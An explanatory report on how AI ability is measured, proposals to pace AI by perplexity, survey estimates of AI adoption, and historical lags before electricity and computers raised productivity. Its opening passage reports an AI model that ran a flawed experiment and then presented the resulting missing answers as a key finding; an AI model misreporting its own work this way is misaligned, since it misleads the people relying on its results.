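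One of the failures shows how hard such work is to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but did not let them write enough to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete might have passed this work.

Newer models did no better against the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met it on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index. The failure of all six models is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks, since it had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, models could take over more and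 more of its work while still failing every task on the test.

METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

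Yet that same autumn, AI solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow described the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

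Both results came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, which makes it practical to try a huge number of ideas and discard the ones that fail. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used about 100 years of working time. Automatic checking also helps in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, but no program can check whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth asking. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and math but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

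AI's level of ability therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. It can produce proofs like these, which the best mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but its work on Epoch's tasks does not yet meet the standard expected of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on tests and in daily use. He compared extrapolated time horizons with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, he obtained the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on Epoch's index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

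### Pacing AI by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies decide when to slow down by measuring how far AI exceeds human ability. The companies would agree on limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

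The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next:

perplexity = exp(average of -log(probability of the actual next token))

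If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it picked at random from eight options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that because people's writing is partly unpredictable. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued for perplexity as a measure and published the company's own figures. He argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. Perplexity also has a practical advantage over an exam, because it has no set of questions for a model to exhaust.

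Perplexity does not capture all progress in AI's abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet within that period, METR's estimates of the time horizon rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Most of the progress came from later training and from reasoning. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that progress is accelerating.

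Models from different companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Measuring loss per character solves this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

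In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as the best models' ability overall, as measured by Epoch's index. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put more effort into later stages of training.

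## How widely and deeply is AI used?

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US businesses used AI, about 41% of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI. Allen (2026) took these figures from three surveys he considers high-quality in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The figures differ because the survey researchers counted different things and asked different questions.

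### Counting firms or counting people

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which counts each firm once, regardless of size. The 41% comes from the survey of working-age adults by Bick and colleagues. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed, which asked executives about their firms and weighted each answer by the firm's number of employees.

The adoption rate can depend heavily on whether it is counted by firm or by employee, because firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% counted by employee.

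Large firms use AI more than small ones. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using Census Bureau data, that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Allen thinks differences in who is counted are most likely the main reason the surveys disagree. But weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

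Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, while the Census Bureau asked a single question about the last two weeks. If only large language models count, the Atlanta Fed's figure falls to 54%.

Survey results may also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Executives usually know more, but Allen suggests they may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes the firm look efficient.

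The Census Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses in each two-week survey round, but only about 20,000 reply. In a discussion published by the Richmond Fed (2026), a speaker cited a survey of chief financial officers that put adoption at about 58%, but questioned whether some 750 respondents could represent six million firms. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The greater risk is that firms interested in AI are more likely to reply.

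The share of workers counted as using AI depends heavily on the period a survey asks about. In November 2025, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. In a poll that month for NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 45% of respondents said they never used AI at their workplace, which leaves 55% who used it at least occasionally. This figure may be higher because NORC's question covered all AI, and because asking how often people do something can remind them of rare occasions.

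### The wording of the question

Even an honest, well-informed manager may not know whether their business "uses AI". Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make its products with one that has only automated its customer service.

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, although firms had little time to change how they used AI.

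The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses this change to examine why 35 to 40% of US workers used AI on the job when only 5 to 7% of firms seemed to. European Union statisticians ask firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose. Of the firms that do, only 21% use AI in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

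If the same pattern held in the United States, the 7% of firms using AI in production in early 2025 would imply 34% using it for any purpose, and the 10% in October would imply 45%. But only 17% of firms reported using AI when asked the new question. The increase from 10% to 17% is about a fifth of the gap between 10% and 45%, and also about a fifth of the gap between the 10% of firms and the 41% of workers.

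The St. Louis Fed nevertheless concludes that the puzzle was mostly a measurement problem. It suspects that more firms say yes when given a list of technologies than when asked one general question, and notes that the Census Bureau found higher rates when it asked more detailed questions. This is plausible, but the change in wording doesn't prove it. American firms may not follow the European pattern. The shares of firms and workers using AI also don't have to match, since a few large firms can employ most of the workers who use it.

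Estimates of AI use also differ in whether they count AI built into other software. The Census Bureau's newer guidance counts AI tools "provided as part of software workflows", according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Bick and colleagues ask people about generative AI and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, so someone whose email program finishes sentences automatically might well answer no. For this reason, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) treats its figures as a lower bound.

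Changing a survey question also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. A Census economist who spoke to Ramp opposed the new wording because it would end the series that began in 2023. An unbroken series would have been useful. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data that appeared to show adoption falling among large companies. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the new question, adoption rose steadily through 2026 in firms of every size and reached 40.7% in those with 250 or more employees.

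AI adoption among all businesses reached 24.6% in the Census Bureau's survey of September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Businesses had predicted this fairly well. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months.

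The table below gives the main figures, including those from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, an online monitor updated in November 2026, and from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), an international study that includes the Atlanta Fed's survey.

| Source | Date | Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
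| Census Bureau, old wording | October 2025 | US businesses | Used AI in producing goods or services in the last two weeks? | 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | November 2025 | US businesses | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | 17% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | September–October 2026 | US businesses | Same | 24.6% |
| Atlanta Fed | November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employees | Does the firm use any of seven AI technologies? | 78% |
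| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | Firms in four countries | Does the firm use AI? | 69% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | US workers aged 18–64 | Do you use generative AI for your job? | 45% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | US adults aged 18–64 | Do you use generative AI, at work or outside it? | 62% |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | May 2026 | US individuals | Use of generative AI in personal or work life | 62% |
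| Stanford HAI | 2025 | US adults aged 18–64 | Use of generative AI at work or outside it | 53% |

The last three rows all come from the survey by Bick and colleagues. Stanford HAI pools each year's results, and the four quarterly figures for 2025 average 52.6%. The higher figure for May 2026 therefore reflects growth. Because the two Stanford sources use the same survey, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

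That survey shows no clear slowdown. Adoption rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. The latest quarterly rise was 3.9 points, but each survey has only about 5,000 respondents, so a single quarter's change is uncertain by about two points. Other surveys differ on whether use at work is rising. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, one recent series shows a decline, while Gallup's shows continued growth.

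### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to recruit executives and asked the same questions in each country. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. Text generation was the most common use, at 41% of firms, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and older firms were less likely to.

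More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours. That average covers only chief executives and finance managers, and a programmer at the same firm might use AI all day. It is nevertheless sometimes quoted as a measure of how little firms use AI.

More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee. A Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 found similar results for employment. In that survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

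These answers are good evidence against large effects at most firms, but executives could easily miss small ones. Sales per employee change every year for many reasons, and few managers could tell whether AI had added 1%. Many firms had also used AI for only part of the three years.

The same executives expected much more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average |
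|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% |
| Output | +0.8% |
| Employment | -0.7% |

Productivity here means output per worker. About half of the expected gain comes from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The expected gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year. US executives expected 2.25%, or about three quarters of a point a year. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that the expected fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. US employees instead expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

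Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives can forecast well because they know their own firms, and no outside expert knows every part of the economy. That knowledge is an advantage, but adding up their forecasts creates problems. A firm may expect higher sales because AI will help it take customers from a rival, which adds little to national output. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet.

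Executives expect the share of firms using AI to grow little. In a survey of firms in seven countries from May to July 2026, reported by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, on net only 4% expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. In most of the countries, firms expected their use of generative AI to decline. If they are right that few more firms will adopt AI, most of the productivity gains they hope for will have to come from using AI more deeply or using better AI.

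### Measuring depth

Hours of use are the most direct measure of how deeply AI is used. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, reports that US workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. The 2026 figure is well above the 0.5 to 3.5% that Narayanan cited. Most of the growth came from new users. The share of workers who had used generative AI in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period, while Bick and colleagues found that the average time each user spent using it at work per week stayed flat.

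Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their work hours, or about 21 minutes for every hour in which they used it. If they spent all the saved time on equally productive work, output per hour would rise by a little over 2%. But they were guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, and some may have taken longer breaks instead of doing more work.

Hours of use also become less informative as AI works more independently. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people use its Claude models to produce blog posts and articles. In its chat and Cowork products, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, an agent that can carry out long tasks, the median session contained a single human instruction. A worker who switches to Claude Code might spend fewer hours using AI while giving it more of the work.

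Bick and colleagues also measured depth of use by task. For each worker's occupation, they chose the ten most important tasks from a government database, then asked the worker which of these they did and which they regularly did with help from AI. They combined four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.

In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, and in one out of six, more than 70% did. Rates ranged from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer and information research scientists. The highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, so many people who did the same task didn't use AI for it.

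This could change even if the models don't improve. Workers with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn to use it on one task and then try it on others. But the survey counts a task the same whether AI does a tenth of it or nearly all of it, and omits tasks outside the top ten.

Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with several measures of exposure, meaning the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure accounted for only 5 to 53% of the variation in use between occupations, depending on the measure. Clerical workers, for example, used AI less than their exposure would suggest. A forecaster who treats exposure as adoption will misjudge which workers are using AI.

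Spending records can measure AI adoption without relying on anyone's memory. Ramp, which sells software for managing company expenses, counts a business as an AI adopter if it pays for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% did in September 2026. Ramp's data cover only a sample of about 85,000 businesses, although the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses.

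Ramp's rate is more than twice the Census Bureau's for about the same time, even though paying for AI should be less common than using it, because many tools are free. The Census Bureau may be undercounting, as Ramp argues, but Ramp has an interest in promoting its own index, and businesses that buy its software are probably also quicker to buy AI. The index measures breadth, since a $20 subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. The amount spent would be a better measure of depth, although falling prices can hide growing use.

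Consultancies have an interest too. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, found in a survey in May and June 2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organizations that regularly used AI. Benaich, himself a technology investor, notes that 36% of the respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

AI companies can observe use directly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort a million conversations with Claude by occupational task. Coding made up 36% of use. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use was handing over tasks for Claude to complete, compared with about half in the Claude app.

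The results depend on which model sorts the conversations. When Appel and colleagues sorted the same conversations with an older version of Claude, the share of such use in the app was 45% instead of 49%. A larger problem is that the sorting model usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data fall under editing written material, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. This category may include both a lawyer's conversation about revising a contract and a scientist's about revising a paper. Rankings of tasks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the survey correlate only weakly, at below 0.4 for every pair.

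Anthropic's logs of Claude use omit its competitors' customers and everyone who doesn't use AI, so they can't show how widespread AI use is. A rising share of conversations about science could mean that scientists are using Claude more or that programmers are using it less. Anthropic now surveys its users too, but about 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The company sells the product it is studying and decides which results to publish, though it releases much of the underlying data, so other researchers can check parts of the work.

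### Did generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

The claim that generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet rests mainly on a survey by Bick and colleagues. They modeled their questions on those the Census Bureau used for computers from 1984 to 2003, so the comparison with the PC is fairly close. The comparison with the internet is looser because the US survey data in Stanford HAI's chart begin in 2001, six years after the chosen starting date of 1995. Figures for the earlier years come from the UN's International Telecommunication Union and cover people of all ages. Including young children and retirees probably makes the early internet look less popular than it was among working-age adults.

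Counting from an earlier date can considerably shrink AI's lead in adoption speed. Appel and colleagues write that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two. But OpenAI began offering developers access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, and counted from then, generative AI took more than four years to reach that level. For ordinary users, 2022 is still the better starting date. The PC's starting date is also debatable. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977, four years before the IBM PC, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower.

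Price matters more. The IBM PC cost at least $1,565 in 1981 (over $5,000 in today's money), while ChatGPT was free from its first day and ran on phones, computers and internet connections people already had. Appel and colleagues attribute much of the speed of AI's adoption to this existing infrastructure and to the ease of typing or speaking a request. Other free online services, such as search engines and social networks, would be a better comparison.

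Use at work supports this explanation. Generative AI's lead over personal computers is much smaller there, where employers usually bought the computers and price was less of an obstacle for users. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* describes generative AI as spreading "as rapidly as" personal computers did in the 1980s, which agrees with the research Barr cites on use at work.

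Even among individuals, who have adopted generative AI quickly, most users do not use it daily. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of them use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

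## How long did electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

AI has spread quickly, but it has had little measured effect on productivity so far. People who expect a large effect later often point to electricity and computers, which were in use for many years before productivity growth sped up.

### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this argument in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan had working light bulbs by 1879, and Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881. But around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories (Pethokoukis 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

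A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Belts connected the shaft to the machines. At first, owners who switched to electricity mostly replaced the engine and kept the shafts. Many later used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the machines still had to stand near the shafts.

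The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories without heavy overhead shafts could be lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant faster, and change one department without stopping the others. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) likewise treats the extra output per worker and per machine as more important than the energy savings.

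Factories took decades to switch from steam to electricity because it rarely paid to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and architects and engineers had to work out new designs for many kinds of factory. Electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. The surge began 38 years after Edison's first power stations.

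Higher wages also contributed to the surge in American factories' productivity, because they gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, but they had no comparable surge. Their TFP grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suggest the difference arose because American managers had more experience with high wages and American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

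### Solow's remark about computers

In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labor productivity growth had slowed to about 1.5% a year in the 1970s and stayed low while businesses bought more and more computers.

David replied that it was too early to be disappointed. In 1990 the microprocessor was 20 years old, about as old as the light bulb was in 1900. Computers were also still a small part of business equipment. David and Wright cite estimates that computing and office machinery provided 1.5% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and 14% in 1990.

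From about 1995, labor productivity grew by nearly 3% a year, a boom that most forecasters missed. Some of the gains came from making computers, which became better and cheaper very quickly, and some from using them, for example in shops that could now track their stock. Growth fell back to about 1.5% a year after 2005.

The boom made David look prescient. In 1999, he and Wright wrote that the history of electricity gave good reason not to dismiss computers. But they cautioned that it could not show that a productivity surge was inevitable, or when one would come, because that depended on decisions businesses and governments had yet to make.

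### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure output. Retraining people, redesigning processes and developing new products are investments, but the national accounts leave out many of them because their results are hard to count.

Suppose an economy's workers and machines could make 100 units of goods a year. For four years, people spend time worth 3 units a year on reorganization. Once it is complete, the 12 units invested start to yield 15% a year, or 1.8 units.

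| Period | Measured output | Uncounted reorganization | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each of the four years | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Afterward | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 |

Measured productivity falls by 3%, then jumps by 4.9%. Of the 4.8 extra units, 3 come from people going back to their ordinary work and 1.8 from the new way of working. The official figures show the same number of workers and machines throughout, so the whole jump appears as TFP growth. A statistician who had counted the 12 units as capital would have found no dip and no unexplained jump.

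The measured growth rate is therefore too low while firms build up this hidden capital and too high when they start to benefit from it. Once investment in it is steady, the error in the growth rate disappears.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the hidden capital. If firms that buy $1 million of computers tend to be worth $3 million more, the other $2 million may be the value of the training and new processes that came with the computers. They estimate that the level of US TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for much of the effect, while AI's effect was "small but growing". But high share prices can also come from monopoly power or a bubble, so applying this method to AI companies today would be risky.

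The J-curve is also little help in telling a delay from a failure. In the example, measured output is 97 during the reorganization whether or not the effort will succeed, and it returns to 100 if the effort fails.

### Eight years to a payoff, twelve to the peak

In July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs estimated how long the computer J-curve had lasted by comparing US industries' investment in information and communications technology with their later productivity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The investment modestly slowed productivity growth for four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

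The 0.6 points is the effect of raising the technology's share of an industry's capital stock by one percentage point, as Zhao (2026) explains in a Chinese summary of the study for the news site Wallstreetcn. It is not a forecast for the whole economy. An industry that raised the share by half a point would gain about 0.3 points at the peak.

Lichtenberg treats the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 as the equivalent of the IBM PC's in 1981. That puts the payoff from AI around 2030 at the earliest and the peak around 2034. Other starting dates give very different answers:

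| Starting point | Significant gains (year 8) | Peak (year 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough, 2012 | 2020 | 2024 |
| The transformer, 2017 | 2025 | 2029 |
| GPT-3 opened to developers, 2020 | 2028 | 2032 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2030 | 2034 |

The study counts from when an industry invests rather than from when a product comes out, so none of these dates quite fits it. Firms are still increasing their investment in AI. By Peng's estimates, money they spend in 2028 would have its largest effect in 2040.

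Peng's explanation for the delay resembles David's. Each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in reorganizing work. Spending on reorganization began to rise quickly only in the mid-1990s, and the largest gains went to the industries that invested most in redesigning work, not to those that bought computers first.

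AI hardware is now growing faster as a share of capital than computers did at the same stage, but reorganization appears to be slower than in the 1990s. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of spending in 2026 on AI-related software, training and reorganization. According to Semafor, the largest technology companies will probably spend about $700 billion this year on data centers and other infrastructure. At $1.70 of software, training and reorganization per dollar of infrastructure, that would call for almost $1.2 trillion. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because many of those data centers serve foreign customers or train new models.

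### Do booms begin when half of businesses have adopted?

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs had proposed a simpler rule in March 2023. They wrote that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer both started about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Annual labor productivity growth was then about 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade.

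The 20-year figure covers two very different lags. Hatzius and colleagues date the electric motor to about 1890 and the personal computer to 1981. In a later comparison, Goldman Sachs dates the productivity booms to 1919–1929 and 1996–2005, which gives lags of 29 and 15 years. If AI's lag fell within that range, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its boom would start between 2037 and 2051.

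The adoption threshold gives earlier dates, but they depend on which measure of adoption is used. AI has passed 50% in Ramp's spending data and in the Atlanta Fed's survey, so by those measures the boom should have begun. The Census Bureau's figure is only 24.6%, and at its recent pace of about eight percentage points a year, it would reach 50% in late 2029. Goldman Sachs has also stated the rule in terms of "affected businesses", and people could disagree about which businesses to count. The bank expected AI to have a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027.

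Even for electricity, the halfway mark that David and Wright report for 1919 is a share of factory power, not of businesses. Britain also fits poorly with the rule that productivity rises once half of businesses adopt a technology, since its factories electrified about as fully as American ones but their productivity gained much less. Adoption by half of businesses may only be a sign that many of them have had time to reorganize.

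### Have the gains already begun?

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, argued in the Financial Times that the AI takeoff was finally visible. He estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

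His argument relied partly on new employment data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing solidly. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity must have been higher. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about 0.25% of US employment, so the revision by itself adds about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

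A bigger difficulty is that productivity growth picked up about three years before ChatGPT came out. US labor productivity has grown by roughly 2% a year since the end of 2019, up from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Growth also exceeded 2.5% in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI. Generative AI may have added to growth in 2025, but something else must have started the pickup, possibly the wave of new businesses founded after the pandemic.

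The time savings that workers report are also too small to explain the whole increase. The St. Louis Fed puts them at 2.2% of work hours, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch. Even if workers had turned every saved minute into output, that would account for about half of the 1.3-point difference between Brynjolfsson's 2.7% and the earlier average.

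Brynjolfsson cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. His theory also implies a reason for caution, that official figures overstate productivity growth during a harvest. A harvest in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with Peng's finding that firms have been slow to reorganize.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, wrote that same week that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". He said a J-curve might or might not explain this. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Goldman Sachs still saw no widespread productivity gains. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in October Apollo found "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the big technology companies. However, profits are a poor measure of productivity, because competition can lead companies to pass the gains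 on to customers.

### Installation and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez counts five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century, and divides each into two periods. During installation, investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure, usually until a bubble bursts. During deployment, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and more people share in the gains. In between, governments and other institutions have to adapt. Perez places the British railway mania of the 1840s in the installation period and the mid-Victorian boom that followed in the deployment period.

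Where this scheme places AI depends on whether AI is a new revolution. If it is, today's spending on data centers looks like installation, which would put AI early in its revolution. But Perez argued in a 2024 essay, "What Is AI's Place in History?", that AI is part of the information revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, which would make it a late arrival. The investor Jerry Neumann agrees, and in 2025 compared AI to container shipping, which arrived late in the age of mass production and made goods cheaper without starting a new revolution. The phases also have no fixed length, so forecasters can't use the scheme to date the payoff.

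People who think AI is in its installation period often compare its investment with earlier booms as a share of GDP. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in mid-2025 that spending on AI data centers was about a fifth of the peak for American railroads and had passed the telecom peak of the dot-com years. By contrast, investingLive (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs in October put AI investment at less than 1% of US GDP, compared with 2 to 5% in earlier booms such as electrification and the dot-com era. In an earlier article, Goldman Sachs had put the peak for investment in electricity and personal computers at no more than 2%, so the benchmark depends on what analysts include.

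AI spending has since grown quickly. If all of this year's $700 billion were spent in the United States, it would equal about 2% of GDP. investingLive's *Why Goldman Sachs says AI spending is sustainable* (2025) reports that Goldman had expected that level in 2027 and 2028. Comparing AI investment with past peaks can't show whether it is near its own, because booms can peak at different shares of GDP. AI chips also become outdated within years, while railroad track lasts for decades, so the same share of GDP spent on AI builds less lasting infrastructure.

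### How good is the analogy?

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and economists chose them after both had produced booms. Nuclear power, which many people in the 1950s expected to transform the economy, rarely appears in these comparisons. The definition of a general-purpose technology doesn't determine which technologies to include. David and Wright complain that published lists run from the waterwheel to the laser, and wonder whether history has been long enough for so many technological revolutions.

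Including steam power makes the range of delays much wider. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam contributed most to British productivity growth after 1850, some 80 years after James Watt's 1769 patent.

Forecasters can also use the size of a past productivity boom without including the delay before it. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarizes a study by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates the size of AI's effect from earlier booms. If AI matches electricity in 1920s Europe, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it matches the American digital boom, it would add 0.8 points. Over ten years, these gains would raise productivity by about 14% or 8%. Aghion and Bunel start the electricity-sized gains in 2024, though they note that electricity took about 30 years to produce them.

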